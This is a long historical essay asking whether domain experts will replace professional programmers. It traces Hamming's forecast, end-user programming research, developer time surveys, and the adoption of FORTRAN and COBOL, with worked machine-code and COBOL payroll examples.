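# Will domain experts replace professional programmers? The evidence from FORTRAN to coding agents

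## The prediction and three ways to test it

For most of the history of computing, people have needed special training to write programs. Since the 1950s, new ways of instructing computers have repeatedly led people to predict that the physicist, accountant or nurse who has a problem will write the program to solve it, and that specialist programmers will fade away. People have said so of FORTRAN and COBOL (two programming languages of the 1950s), of spreadsheets, and of tools that build applications from forms and ready-made parts. They now say it of language models that turn plain English into code. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, told a London audience in June 2025 that "The new programming language is called Human", a line that *Position* (2026) quotes and argues against.

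In *The Art of Doing Science and Engineering*, Richard Hamming wrote that by 2020 he expected it to be "fairly universal practice for the expert in the field of application" to prepare the program, in place of computer experts who knew nothing of the field (Hamming, 1997, ch. 4, p. 30). Hamming was a mathematician who spent thirty years at Bell Telephone Laboratories and then taught military officers at the US Naval Postgraduate School, in a course that he developed into the book. He used 2020 throughout the course because it was a convenient year to aim his students at, "a sort of 20/20 foresight". He did not derive the date from a trend, so a few years either way should not count for much.

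### Why Hamming expected it

His reason was that the person who knew the problem usually had to explain it to someone who knew the programming language, and the explanation introduced mistakes. In an example from his own work in Chapter 18, he was simulating a Navy interception for a friend, a problem equivalent to 28 simultaneous differential equations, in which certain values could not exceed 1. Hamming wrote the program to cut those values down to 1 at the end. Before running it, he made the friend go through the code with him in raw binary. When they reached the limit, the friend objected that it was on a fin, not a voltage, so the program had to apply it at every step.

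For example, a calculation might start at 0, add 3 and then subtract 2, with a ceiling of 1. If the ceiling applies at every step, the running value goes to 1 and then to −1. If it applies only to the output, the running value goes to 3 and then to 1, and the output is 1 both times. Both men had looked at the same equations, and neither doubted what they meant. Hamming thought that tests with real aircraft would probably not have exposed the error either.

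He drew a weaker rule from this than his forecast, that someone who understood what was being simulated must take part in the detailed programming. The friend caught the mistake, but a programmer had to write the simulation in binary and make the friend read it. The case is good evidence for involving the expert, but we can learn little from it about whether the expert could manage alone.

Hamming thought this required a language that suited people who were not programmers. He wanted designers to judge a language by "how well it fits the human animal as it is", including its school training, and he complained that programmers kept designing languages for logicians. People are unreliable, so a language for them needs enough redundancy that a reader can lose part of a message and still understand it. He put the redundancy of spoken English at around 60 per cent and of written English at around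 40 per cent. APL, a very terse programming language, had almost none, and changing one letter could give a program a completely different meaning.

In *History of Computers*, a lecture on the same material, Hamming (1995) described a language he had written in the 1950s for an IBM machine. According to the transcript kept by the Naval Postgraduate School, he wanted it to be so easy that physicists, chemists and engineers "could not refuse to learn it". He said that people who could not program did not know what to ask of a computer. The lecture does not include the forecast for 2020, so he may have added it for the book.

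Hamming's forecast does not include language models. Two pages later, he discussed neural networks, programs that adjust themselves from examples of inputs and acceptable outputs, and called them in a way a solution to "the programming problem". But he meant that a network could do a job in place of a program. He did not suggest that a network might write programs for an expert, and he dropped the subject for lack of room. In his three chapters on artificial intelligence, he covers games, geometry proofs, music, medical diagnosis and whether machines can think, and never returns to the forecast.

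He was sceptical of artificial intelligence as an aid to programming. Japan's "fifth generation" computer project had promised such help, and he had correctly predicted that it would fail, because he saw nobody on it studying how language carries ideas. His forecast therefore depended on better-designed languages, and by his own account hardly anyone was working out how to design them. In Chapter 7 he also doubted that a large part of the population could learn programming in the classical sense, by which he meant analysing a situation carefully and then specifying in detail what the machine should do.

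### Domain experts, professionals and end-user programming

Hamming's expert in the field is what later writers call a domain expert, someone trained in the field a program serves, such as physics, accounting or nursing, rather than in programming. A professional programmer, who may also be called a developer or engineer, earns a living mainly by writing and maintaining software for other people to use. A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data, not from handwritten rules. Neural networks of the 1990s fit this definition, but the learned systems that matter here are mostly language models that write code.

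*The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (Ko, Abraham and colleagues, 2011) defines end-user programming as writing a program mainly for the result it gives its author, and not for the public. The term causes the most confusion because it sounds like a name for what beginners do, but the definition depends on the program's purpose, not the programmer's skill. A biologist with twenty years of C++ experience who writes a private analysis is doing end-user programming, and so is a professional developer who writes a small tool to visualize data while debugging. If that developer shares the tool with the team, the activity changes, because the tool now has to work for people with other needs.

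Ko and colleagues therefore treat purpose as a scale, with no sharp line between a program for five people and a program for fifty. They also apply the term to activities rather than to kinds of people. In their example, an accountant keeps a spreadsheet at home to track a family loan, which is end-user programming, and maintains another at work that colleagues use every year to prepare taxes, which mostly is not. Recent work on language models still uses this definition. Sun (2026), in *Injectra*, repeats it for people who alter their desktop software with the help of language models. *Bespoke Visual Assistance* (2026) applies it to blind and low-vision people who build their own aids with coding agents, which are language models that write, run, test and correct code over many steps with little supervision.

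Whether someone is trained as a programmer is separate from whom their program is for. A nurse who writes a shift planner for a whole hospital is a domain expert, but this is not end-user programming, because the planner is not just for the nurse's own use. It also raises most of the problems that professional programmers are paid to handle.

### The parts of software work

Somebody has to decide what software should do, write it, test it, and then maintain it, often for years. Arguments about who will "write the software" tend to consider only the writing, which takes up a small part of a professional's week. In *Time Warp* (2025), developers at Microsoft reported spending about 12 per cent of their time on meetings and communication, 11 per cent on coding, 9 per cent on debugging (finding and fixing errors), 6 per cent on designing new systems and 5 per cent on reviewing code. *Knowledge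 Activation* (2026) reports that the sample was 484 developers and that they wanted to spend 20 per cent of their time coding.

Other estimates are higher. The participants in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) reported spending 29 per cent of the week writing code, 17 per cent in meetings, 14 per cent debugging and 10 per cent running tests. Much of the gap probably comes from how each questionnaire divides the week, since *Knowledge Activation* also cites a figure of more than 60 per cent for coding broadly defined to include debugging and tidying old code. If the two narrower figures are right, a tool that wrote code instantly and changed nothing else would save a professional between a tenth and three tenths of the week.

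Domain experts have an advantage in deciding what a program should do. Ko and colleagues point out that people who program for themselves set their own requirements, so they understand them easily and can change them without asking anyone. They rarely write a specification, a statement of what the program must do that is exact enough to settle the unusual cases. A professional usually has to learn the requirements by interviewing and negotiating with customers and users. The experts' advantage shrinks as the number of users grows, because an expert who programs for a department has to find out what the department wants.

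The evidence on checking and maintaining programs points the other way. The same survey of research describes end-user programmers as overconfident about testing and opportunistic in debugging, and professionals as cautious and systematic. The survey calls this a coarse summary and attributes the difference mainly to priorities. For someone whose real job is teaching or chemistry, the program is a means to an end, while professionals spend more time testing and maintaining code than developing it.

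The parts do not come in a neat order, either. Hamming advised programmers to choose their acceptance test, the check that the program is right, before they start. But he admitted that often nobody has a well-defined job to hand over, and that people discover what the problem is by programming it. This strengthens the case for the domain expert, who is best placed to notice what the half-finished program reveals.

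Learned systems have reached some parts of the work sooner than others. Developers in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software With and Without* (2026) handed design decisions to AI, but they appeared to find and fix bugs about as much as before and kept control of unit tests, the small automatic checks on single pieces of code. In an earlier study that the paper cites, however, 61 per cent of respondents used AI to generate tests. The design decisions here concern how a program works inside. Laurie Voss, who works in AI evaluation and writes as Seldo (2026), expects in *We are all Product Engineers now* that deciding what a program should do for people will remain human work the longest. In Voss's ordering, the cost of writing code has already collapsed, reviewing and maintaining it come next, and shipping and scaling it follow. Voss acknowledges assuming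 that agents will eventually take over the whole cycle.

### Three claims inside "replace"

Someone who says that domain experts will replace professional programmers may be making any of three claims:

1. The majority claim: most people who write programs are not professional programmers.
2. The dependence claim: domain experts write the software that organisations depend on.
3. The employment claim: fewer people work as professional programmers.

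Each claim can be true without the others. Millions of office workers could write small programs for themselves while companies kept hiring professionals to build all their important software. Hamming made versions of two of the claims on the same page. He thought it likely that non-experts would do the bulk of the programming "in the near future", which is close to the majority claim, although he meant the amount of programming, not the number of people. His forecast for 2020 is a strong form of the dependence claim. He made no forecast about programmers' jobs, and he thought it hopeless to work out whether computers had destroyed more jobs in general than they had created.

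The majority claim could be tested with surveys that ask people whether they write formulas, scripts or other programs, compared with a count of professionals. The result depends heavily on what counts as a program. Ko and colleagues use a definition broad enough to include setting a video recorder to tape a show, which makes the claim true almost automatically. Hamming had seen the same problem and wrote that if getting money from a bank machine is programming, then most people can become programmers. The best-known comparison, of American professionals with people who use spreadsheets and databases at work, also counts many who may never have written a formula. A fairer test would count people who have made something that runs again on new data, and the claim would fail if there were fewer of them than professionals. The count should probably include people who describe a program to a language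 model and never read the code, since Ko and colleagues take programming to include planning a program as well as writing it.

The dependence claim needs different evidence, which is harder to get. Ideally one would list the systems an organisation could not work without (payroll, billing, patient records) and find out who wrote each one, who checks it and who repairs it. The claim would hold if domain experts such as accountants and nurses did all of this for a large share of the list. It would fail if organisations regularly handed such programs over to professionals once enough people relied on them, or never let domain experts build them. In many cases an expert will write a program and a professional will look after it, so the four parts of the work need separate answers. Disasters are hard to interpret, because a costly error in an accountant's spreadsheet suggests that nobody checked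 it properly but also shows that the organisation depended on it.

The obvious way to test the employment claim is to look at official job counts, vacancies and pay. A fall in jobs would support the claim but would not show that domain experts had caused the fall. A recession can cut hiring, and professionals with better tools may need fewer colleagues to produce the same software. To show that domain experts were responsible, one would also have to find them doing work that professionals used to do. A rise in jobs would count against the claim, though each program could still take much less labour if people bought much more software as it got cheaper. The results also depend on which job titles are counted. American statistics count "computer programmers" separately from "software developers", so one series can fall for years while the other rises.

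## FORTRAN: scientists write their own programs, 1954 to today

Before 1954, almost everyone who programmed a computer used either machine language, the numeric codes that the hardware executed, or assembly language, which gave those codes short names but still needed roughly one line for each machine step. Memory was a row of numbered cells, and the programmer chose a cell for each number and referred to it by its address, the number of the cell. Even a small correction was awkward, because inserting a forgotten instruction shifted all the later ones and changed their addresses. Hamming remembered that people instead overwrote one instruction with a jump to an empty stretch of memory, put the missing steps there and jumped back. After enough corrections, the path through the program was as tangled as a can of spaghetti.

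John Backus, who led the FORTRAN project at IBM, wrote in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1978) that the programmers at a computer centre in 1954 usually cost at least as much as the computer, and that debugging took between a quarter and a half of the computer's time. He therefore estimated that programming and debugging accounted for as much as three quarters of the cost of running a computer. If the programmers and the machine cost $100 each, the programmers plus half of the machine's time come to $150 out of $200. He expected this share to rise as computers got cheaper, and in late 1953 he proposed FORTRAN (short for formula translation) to his manager. He wrote in *Programming in America in the 1950s* that the project began with this cost problem, not with "some brainstorm about the beauty of programming in mathematical notation".

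He also wanted a language that would "make it possible for engineers and scientists to write programs themselves" for the IBM 704, the company's new scientific computer. Evidence that FORTRAN saved money does not show who was using it, because professionals who worked four times as fast would have solved the cost problem even if no physicist ever learned to program.

### What the compiler did

A compiler is a program that translates another program, usually into machine instructions, before it runs. Backus, in *Automatic Programming* (1958), used the formula for one solution of the quadratic equation Ax² + Bx + C = 0 as an example. In FORTRAN it takes one line:

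`ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A`

One asterisk means multiply, two mean "to the power of", and SQRTF is a library routine for square roots. The equals sign means compute the right-hand side and store the result under the name on the left.

Without FORTRAN, the programmer had to write out each step and choose the cells. Here is a simplified version, with A = 2, B = −14 and C = 20 in cells 101, 102 and 103, and the constant 2.0 in cell 104:

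| Step | Machine step | Running value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Fetch the number in cell 102 | −14 |
| 2 | Divide by the number in cell 104 | −7 |
| 3 | Store the result in cell 105 | −7 |
| 4 | Multiply by the number in cell 105 | 49 |
| 5 | Store the result in cell 106 | 49 |
| 6 | Fetch the number in cell 101 | 2 |
| 7 | Multiply by the number in cell 103 | 40 |
| 8 | Store the result in cell 107 | 40 |
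| 9 | Fetch the number in cell 106 | 49 |
| 10 | Subtract the number in cell 107 | 9 |
| 11 | Jump to the square-root routine and return | 3 |
| 12 | Subtract the number in cell 105 | 10 |
| 13 | Divide by the number in cell 101 | 5 |
| 14 | Store the result in cell 108 (ROOT) | 5 |

B/2 appears twice in the formula, but the compiler produced code that calculated it only once. Because the exponent was the whole number 2, the code also squared the number with a single multiplication instead of calling a slower general routine for powers. If the user had written 2.0, the program would have called that routine, so a scientist still had to know a few things about the machine. On average, one FORTRAN statement produced about seven machine instructions, not counting library routines.

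Loops and tables of numbers were harder to translate. The 704 had three index registers, small counters that the machine used to shift an address so that one instruction could work its way through a table. The compiler had six sections:

1. The first section read the whole program, translated the arithmetic and filed everything else in tables.
2. The second worked out efficient instructions for loops and for references to tables, as though the 704 had an unlimited number of index registers.
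3. The third merged these results into a single program.
4. The fourth divided the program into blocks without branches and simulated a run to estimate how often the machine would execute each block.
5. The fifth used the estimates to fit the program to the three real index registers.
6. The sixth produced the final binary program and added the library routines it needed.

The compiler's second section did much of what an experienced programmer would have done by hand. Suppose a table has columns of 20 numbers, stored one column after another. The simplest way to find the third number in column 8 is to calculate its address from the start of the table, which involves a multiplication. But if the program has just used the third number in column 7, it can add 20 to that number's address instead. When a FORTRAN loop controlled the column number, the compiler could use the addition. Backus thought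 no other compiler handled loops as well until the middle or late 1960s.

### Why speed decided whether people used it

Earlier "automatic programming" systems, meaning any in which the machine did some of the programming, had slowed computers down by a factor of five or ten. Users put up with this partly because the machines had no built-in floating-point arithmetic, which handles very large and very small numbers by keeping track of the decimal point. Programs therefore spent most of their time in floating-point routines, and this hid a lot of inefficiency elsewhere.

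Suppose a handwritten program spent 90 seconds on floating-point arithmetic and 10 seconds on loops and addresses. An automatic programming system that doubled the time spent on loops and addresses would make the program only 10 per cent slower. The 704 did floating-point arithmetic in hardware, about ten times as fast as in software, so the 90 seconds would fall to 9. The handwritten program would then take 19 seconds and the automatic version 29, which is more than 50 per cent slower.

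Backus and his colleagues believed that if FORTRAN produced programs only half as fast as handwritten ones in its first months, its acceptance would be "in serious danger". Computer time was expensive (Hamming remembered paying $300 an hour for the 704's predecessor), and customers had been promised too many systems that turned out to be clumsy. The group therefore saw the compiler as the main problem and, by Backus's account, made up the language as it went along. The compiler took about two and a half years and 18 person-years of work, although the group had kept telling customers it would be ready in about six months. IBM distributed it in April 1957. By 1958 users had found that FORTRAN programs ran about as fast as handwritten ones.

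I think Backus was right about speed, because a notation that scientists liked already existed. J. Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler had an algebraic compiler running at MIT by January 1954, but it slowed the machine by a factor of about ten, and hardly anyone noticed it. Speed is not the only possible explanation, though. Their compiler ran on Whirlwind, a one-of-a-kind computer, while IBM could send its compiler to every 704 customer.

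### What the 1958 figures measured

The best-known figure from FORTRAN's first years is that the language cut the cost of programming and debugging by about 4 to 1. Backus took this from the Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that did a lot of contract programming and kept careful records of programmers' hours and of machine time spent on debugging. The company compared the average cost per working instruction in FORTRAN jobs with that in other jobs written in symbolic machine language. Most 704 sites could not provide accurate costs, so this was probably the best data available, but the comparison was between different jobs, and the easier ones may have been written in FORTRAN.

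The saving was smaller at the laboratories of General Motors. George Ryckman, who supervised computer operations there when FORTRAN arrived, put the overall reduction at 2½ to 1 over a large set of programs, counting both people and computer time. In *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks*, he reported that programming and coding effort fell by a factor of between 5 and 10, not counting the time people spent formulating and analysing the problem. He added that the comparison soon lost much of its meaning because people began to write larger and more complex programs.

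The other famous figure is that FORTRAN produced over half of the machine instructions written for some sixty 704 sites by 1958. Backus based this on recent usage reports and on records from SHARE, the association of 704 users, which listed about sixty installations with 66 machines. In an April survey of 26 sites, more than half used FORTRAN for more than half of their problems, and many used it for 80 per cent or more. The paper's summary says only that the half-of-all-instructions figure is "thought" to be true, so it is best read as an informed estimate. It also counts instructions rather than authors. Because each statement produced about seven instructions, professionals could have been writing most of them.

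### Programmers against FORTRAN

Hamming recalled that almost all programmers opposed FORTRAN. They said nobody could build it, that it would waste machine time and memory if somebody did, and that no respectable programmer would use it even if it worked, because it was "only for sissies". He had already seen similar resistance to symbolic assembly, which let programmers use names in place of numeric codes and addresses. He described the new method to about 100 people eating in an IBM cafeteria, and only one showed any interest.

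Backus called these programmers a "priesthood" who welcomed help with clerical drudgery but were hostile to plans to open programming to more people. Both men were writing long after the events, and both had been on the other side of the argument. But Backus also quoted a 1954 paper in which J. H. Brown and John W. Carr reported that many professional users opposed even the use of decimal numbers and believed that nobody could turn the instruction of machines over to "the uninitiated". This is better evidence than the recollections because it predates FORTRAN.

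Some of the opposition had better grounds than pride. The earlier systems were slow, and Backus remembered promoters who credited theirs with almost human abilities to understand the user. His own group exaggerated too. In its 1954 report, it predicted that FORTRAN would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging", a claim he later quoted with an exclamation mark. The first version of FORTRAN explained mistakes badly. A user who left out a parenthesis might get a message about a "non-zero level reduction", which Ryckman remembered the uninitiated could never understand.

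Hamming wrote that professionals were very slow to take up FORTRAN. If he was right, scientists and engineers were probably doing most of the new programming at 704 sites, because FORTRAN already accounted for a large share of the work there after only eighteen months. At General Motors, staff programmers used FORTRAN to convert much existing work from assembly language, while engineers and scientists elsewhere in the organisation used it to write their own programs.

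### Open and closed shops

Computer centres called these arrangements closed and open shops. The US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories, in the glossary of its *Bibliography* (1961), defined a closed shop as one where a specialised group, whose main professional concern was computers, wrote the programs. In an open shop, the people with the problems wrote their own programs, and the centre looked after the machine.

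General Motors Research employed 15 to 20 full-time programmers, and its managers hoped that training classes and a simpler language would relieve the bottleneck by letting other groups write programs. By the end of 1957, eight months after the compiler arrived, FORTRAN made up 40 per cent of the load on the laboratory's 704. Ryckman said that "a more significant portion" of this came from the other groups than from converting old programs. He estimated that the total workload grew at least three times as fast as it would have if only the staff programmers had written programs, in assembly language. This is the best evidence from the 1950s that FORTRAN moved programming from professionals to domain experts, although it comes from one company and the growth rate is Ryckman's own estimate.

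Scientists at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, were writing programs well before FORTRAN. *Computing at LASL in the 1940s and 1950s* (Lazarus, Voorhees and colleagues, 1978) reports that they normally programmed their own applications, using mostly machine language for the larger ones. In 1953 the laboratory had about 80 computer users outside its computing group. The scientists also operated the computer. Someone running a long job at night could leave an AM radio attached to the machine and do other work while listening for a change in rhythm that might mean something had gone wrong.

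These scientists also had easier systems. One, called SHACO, ran 10 to 15 times slower than a good machine-language program but cut coding and debugging time by a factor of about 20. They used it for short problems they expected to run only a few times, and kept machine language for the big production programs. So physicists at Los Alamos were already programming before FORTRAN, because they needed programs enough to learn machine language. FORTRAN made programming worthwhile for many more people, who no longer had to choose between a program that was easy to write and one that ran fast.

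In the years that followed, scientists did less of the work of operating the computer. General Motors had FORTRAN running under an early operating system within a month, so users no longer had to stand at the machine with their cards in 15-minute sessions. Los Alamos introduced a program for the 704 that ran jobs in batches without the people who wrote them present. Computing staff increasingly operated the machine and looked after the software that every job relied on, whoever had written the job.

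Who wrote the programs is harder to establish for the 1960s. Ryckman said that FORTRAN grew to virtually 100 per cent of General Motors Research's computing and lost share only from the late 1960s, to PL/I, another IBM language. In 1978 it still had half. These figures show that the language lasted, but they don't separate staff programmers from everyone else.

Domain experts could benefit from FORTRAN without writing the code themselves. At Bell Laboratories, Hamming told his programmer to write the next problem in FORTRAN, remove the errors, and then let him test whether it was solving the right problem. FORTRAN let him make this check earlier and after less programming work. Only then could she rewrite the innermost loop in machine language for speed. He thought the two of them produced almost ten times as much as others did with about the same effort.

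### Scientists' code now

Scientists still write their own programs, now in languages such as Python, R and MATLAB as well as FORTRAN. *How Do Scientists Develop and Use Scientific Software?* (2009), by Jo Hannay, Carolyn MacLeod and colleagues, reports an online survey from late 2008 that received almost 2,000 responses. Most respondents had learned about software from colleagues and by teaching themselves rather than in formal courses. Many thought testing was important, but fewer thought they understood it well enough.

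The *UK Research Software Survey* (2014), by Simon Hettrick and colleagues, gives a better estimate of how common this is. They wrote to 1,000 randomly chosen researchers at 15 research universities, and 417 replied. Of these, 56 per cent developed their own software, and about a fifth of those developers had no training in it. People who care about software were probably more likely to answer, so the true share may be lower. Even so, the figure is high for a sample that included the humanities as well as the sciences.

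Checking is the weak point when scientists write their own programs. In 2006 the structural biologist Geoffrey Chang and colleagues retracted a series of papers on the shapes of proteins in cell membranes, after finding that a program used in the laboratory, which was not part of a standard package, had swapped two columns of data. The program ran without error messages and produced plausible structures, and other groups spent years trying to reconcile their results with the wrong ones. A professional could have made the same mistake, but professionals who write software for others usually have someone whose job includes looking for such errors, and small laboratories often do not.

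Universities have responded by hiring research software engineers, whose main job is to write and maintain software for research. The name came out of a workshop in Oxford in March 2012, run by the Software Sustainability Institute, a British group that helps researchers improve their software. Many people were already doing this work under job titles such as "postdoctoral researcher", and universities judged them on papers they had little time to write. University College London set up a central team in 2012, other universities followed, and in 2019 the British association of research software engineers became the Society of Research Software Engineering.

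FORTRAN users depended from the start on professionals who wrote compilers, libraries and operating systems. After 2012, universities also began to employ programmers for the scientific software itself, because a program with fifty groups of users needs somebody to answer questions, fix errors and keep it running on new machines. Scientists can do this work but get little credit for it. The new posts therefore exist partly because of how science rewards people, and they do not prove that scientists cannot maintain software.

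I still think FORTRAN is the prediction's best early success. Within science, it helped make programming an ordinary part of the expert's job, which is most of what the majority claim requires. But Hamming thought it succeeded because it translated the kind of formulas people had been writing since school. A scientist often arrived with a formula that was already a large part of the specification, in a notation close to what the compiler accepted. Business users had nothing comparable. Backus noted in 1958 that languages for commercial data processing were often too rigid to describe the procedures people wanted. COBOL's designers would try English instead.

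FORTRAN's history gives less support to the dependence claim. Scientists wrote a great deal of important software, but universities later found that they needed to hire people to maintain it, many of whom had been researchers. A physicist who becomes a research software engineer is a professional programmer who knows the field. Hamming's forecast left out this possibility.

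## COBOL: English for managers, 1955 to the 1970s

Grace Hopper ran the compiler group at the company that made the Univac computers. In the early 1950s she noticed that very few of the people who processed business data had any mathematical training. Engineers in Berlin and Tokyo knew that SIN meant sine, but payroll and stock departments had no such shared notation. Hopper (1978) recalled in *Keynote Address* that her group went through more than 500 data processing programs, wrote down what people were doing in them, and ended up with about 30 verbs.

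In December 1953 she proposed that people should write mathematical programs in mathematical notation and business programs in English. Her managers replied that computers could not understand English. They did not need to, because the compiler only had to match one pattern of bits with another. After a formal proposal in January 1955, the group built a small working model that could handle about 20 statements. To show how simple the idea was, they ran the same program with the English words replaced by French ones, and then by German ones. Management thought it obvious that a computer built in Philadelphia could not understand French or German, and the group spent four months promising to program it only in English.

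The sales department named the finished product FLOW-MATIC. Its compiler recognised each command by the first and third letters of the verb, so the group had to choose verbs that didn't share both letters, such as DISPLAY and DIVIDE. Hopper later said that because the words were interchangeable, FLOW-MATIC "was never anything but a code". The English was there to help people and made no difference to how well the computer worked.

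The US Air Force's Air Materiel Command adapted FLOW-MATIC for a larger Univac and called the result AIMACO. HOPL's *AIMACO*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of programming languages, reprints a 1960 account by John L. Jones, who worked on it. The project's five objectives were better communication between operating managers and programmers, more control over how systems were developed, shorter schedules, easier modification, and direct comparison of competing computers. None of these required a manager to write a program, and Jones reported that "a large number of programmers" had used AIMACO successfully.

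### What the sponsors of COBOL wanted

By 1959, organisations with computers were worried about paying for the same programs twice. Each manufacturer's machines had their own instructions, so a customer who bought a different computer had to have the old programs rewritten. A survey that year put the average cost of programming at a data processing installation at $800,000, and the cost of translating those programs for new hardware at $600,000. The Department of Defense had 225 computers and another 175 on order, and had spent more than $200 million on programs, or nearly $900,000 for each computer it already had.

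The department agreed to sponsor a common language, and 41 people met at the Pentagon in May 1959. They agreed unanimously that more people should be able to program. A majority wanted the language to use as much English as possible and to be easy to use, even if this made it less powerful. They also wanted it to work on any manufacturer's machine. The effort became known as the Conference on Data Systems Languages (CODASYL). CODASYL gave a committee from six manufacturers and three government agencies about three months to produce an interim language.

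The committee drew heavily on FLOW-MATIC, which had the advantage of already working. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on May 28th*, the programmer Howard Bromberg had a tombstone made for COBOL because he feared it had no future. The museum now has the tombstone. The government printed the first specification in April 1960.

### Who would write it and who would read it

Jean Sammet was one of six people on the subcommittee that did most of the detailed work on COBOL. In *The Early History of COBOL*, excerpted in XPUB's *Materials*, she said the committee meant novice programmers to use the language and managers to read it. This is a much weaker claim than that managers would write programs, since novice programmers are still programmers, and managers who could read a program could check it without replacing the person who wrote it.

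Sammet also acknowledged how little the committee did to achieve even this. It wanted COBOL to be easy for nonprofessionals to use, but gave little thought to making it easy to learn. It concentrated on making the language easy to read, yet "never provided any criteria or tests for readability".

Some people did make the stronger claim, though usually about programming languages in general. HOPL's *COBOL*, in the same encyclopaedia, quotes an October 1959 talk by Charles Katz of General Electric. He described a growing number of "nonprogrammer" users, experts in their own fields who wanted to use the computer to get results quickly. He joked that the traditional programmer was a "delicate piece of equipment" that worked too slowly and cost too much. This is very close to the forecast Hamming made almost forty years later. But the talk was mainly about ALGOL, a language for mathematics, and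 Katz warned that it was absurd to expect common languages to solve every computing problem.

Hopper said in 1978 that her group had been trying to help "plain, ordinary people, who had problems they wanted to solve", some of them in business. Daphne Kilner's report on a 1962 British conference, also in HOPL, records the expectations that people without machine-language skills would write programs after minimal training and that business administrators who knew nothing about computers would be able to follow them.

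The boldest promise about COBOL itself seems to have been that vice-presidents could read it after an afternoon's instruction. Fletcher Jones, the president of Computer Sciences Corporation, which wrote compilers for several manufacturers, told the magazine *Datamation* in 1963 that promoters had made this claim. He called it "a laughable assertion now, as it was then". Jones was not a neutral judge, because his company had helped to design FACT, a competing business language, but he had attended the first CODASYL meeting.

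### A pay calculation

A COBOL program has four divisions. The Identification Division names the program, and the Environment Division connects it to a particular computer, for example by assigning files to tape units. The Data Division describes the information, and the Procedure Division sets out what to do with it. Here are simplified versions of the last two for a small payroll:

```
DATA DIVISION.
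FILE SECTION.
FD  TIME-FILE
    LABEL RECORDS ARE OMITTED
    DATA RECORD IS TIME-CARD.
01  TIME-CARD.
    02  EMPLOYEE-NUMBER   PICTURE 9(5).
    02  HOURS-WORKED      PICTURE 99V9.
    02  HOURLY-RATE       PICTURE 99V99.
    02  DEDUCTIONS        PICTURE 999V99.
WORKING-STORAGE SECTION.
77  GROSS                 PICTURE 9(4)V99.
77  NET                   PICTURE 9(4)V99.

PROCEDURE DIVISION.
START-UP.
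    OPEN INPUT TIME-FILE.
PAY-ROUTINE.
    READ TIME-FILE RECORD AT END GO TO FINISH.
    MULTIPLY HOURS-WORKED BY HOURLY-RATE GIVING GROSS.
    SUBTRACT DEDUCTIONS FROM GROSS GIVING NET.
    DISPLAY EMPLOYEE-NUMBER, NET.
    GO TO PAY-ROUTINE.
FINISH.
    CLOSE TIME-FILE.
    STOP RUN.
```

A payroll clerk could follow most of the Procedure Division without training. The program reads a card, multiplies hours by rate, subtracts the deductions, prints the result and goes back for the next card. COBOL's English removed the problem of notation, and for someone who disliked formulas it did so better than FORTRAN would have.

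The Data Division is harder. The level numbers on the left show what belongs to what, and Gordon College's *Program Organization* explains that 01 is the highest level. Here, the four items at level 02 are parts of the time card. After PICTURE, each 9 represents one digit, 9(5) is short for five of them, and V marks where the decimal point belongs, because nobody punches the point itself into the card. If a card contains the digits 00417385025001225, the computer divides them up like this:

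| Item | Digits on the card | PICTURE | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EMPLOYEE-NUMBER | 00417 | 9(5) | 417 |
| HOURS-WORKED | 385 | 99V9 | 38.5 |
| HOURLY-RATE | 0250 | 99V99 | $2.50 |
| DEDUCTIONS | 01225 | 999V99 | $12.25 |

The gross pay is $96.25 and the net pay is $84.00. But if the programmer leaves out one V and writes 999 for the hours, the computer reads them as 385, and the worker gets $950.25. The sentence MULTIPLY HOURS-WORKED BY HOURLY-RATE is the same in both programs, so a manager who read only the English would not see the error.

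IBM's *Common Business Oriented Language (COBOL) General Information* (1961), a manual with an introduction for complete beginners, warned that if the description of the data was wrong, the computer would still add whatever it found in memory, even letters or punctuation marks. It also said that the Data Division, where the data was described, might need to be written by "someone who has some knowledge of the machine". This was a considerable qualification, since COBOL was meant to let users forget about the machine.

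The order of the steps can go wrong in a similar way. When the computer reads a new card, the contents replace those of the card before. If someone moved the READ sentence down two lines, so that it came just before DISPLAY, every sentence would still make sense, but the program would print each worker's pay next to the next worker's number. (The first card would also cause trouble, since the program would calculate the pay before it had read anything.)

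Errors in the cards are a third difficulty. If a clerk punches 835 instead of 385, the program will pay for 83.5 hours. An experienced payroll clerk would query the card, but a program only does this if someone has thought of the problem and written a test. IBM gave the example IF HOURS-WORKED IS NEGATIVE GO TO ERROR-ROUTINE. The routine might print the faulty record for someone to correct and then continue with the others.

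Another of IBM's examples was IF GROSS-PAY IS LESS THAN 4800 GO TO FICA-CALCULATION. FICA is the American social security tax, which workers then paid only on the first $4,800 of a year's earnings. Suppose a worker has earned $4,750 so far this year and earns $100 this week. The tax should apply to $50 of that. If the program tests the total before adding the week's pay, it goes to the tax calculation, which must then tax only half the week's pay. If it tests the total afterwards, it skips the calculation and the $50 goes untaxed. An accountant would know the right answer but could not tell from IBM's sentence whether the program would produce it.

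IBM told readers of its manual that a programmer had to reduce a problem to a series of steps and then describe those steps to the machine. The manual dealt with the second task. In *The Relationship Between COBOL and Computer Science* (1985), Shneiderman made much the same point about the language itself. He wrote that COBOL's designers apparently thought English would let managers read programs, but that what a program means is at least as challenging as how it is written. He also objected to a textbook that called payroll a relatively simple problem, arguing that nobody who had written a serious payroll program would say so.

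### Adoption and a new occupation

COBOL spread quickly, although many experts disliked it. In December 1960 the same program, with minor changes, ran on an RCA computer and a Univac. IBM announced in late 1962 that COBOL would replace its own language as its main language for business programming. By 1970 COBOL was the most widely used programming language in the world.

COBOL probably spread mainly because of the Defense Department's purchasing rules. Kilner reported that the department, by far the largest owner of computers in the United States, was insisting that every computer it bought be able to use COBOL. Manufacturers could not easily ignore this. Unlike FORTRAN, COBOL did not win on speed. When the US Navy tested the early compilers in 1962, they translated between 3 and 11 statements a minute, so a program of 1,000 statements would have taken between one and a half and five and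 a half hours to compile.

Britain is a useful comparison because the Pentagon was not buying the computers there. A British Computer Society committee advised that it could not recommend COBOL as it stood, and all but one of the manufacturers continued mainly with their own languages. This fits the view that purchasing rules drove adoption in America, but Kilner gave other reasons why COBOL did not catch on in Britain. It assumed magnetic tape, which few British installations had, and British users had invested heavily in existing equipment.

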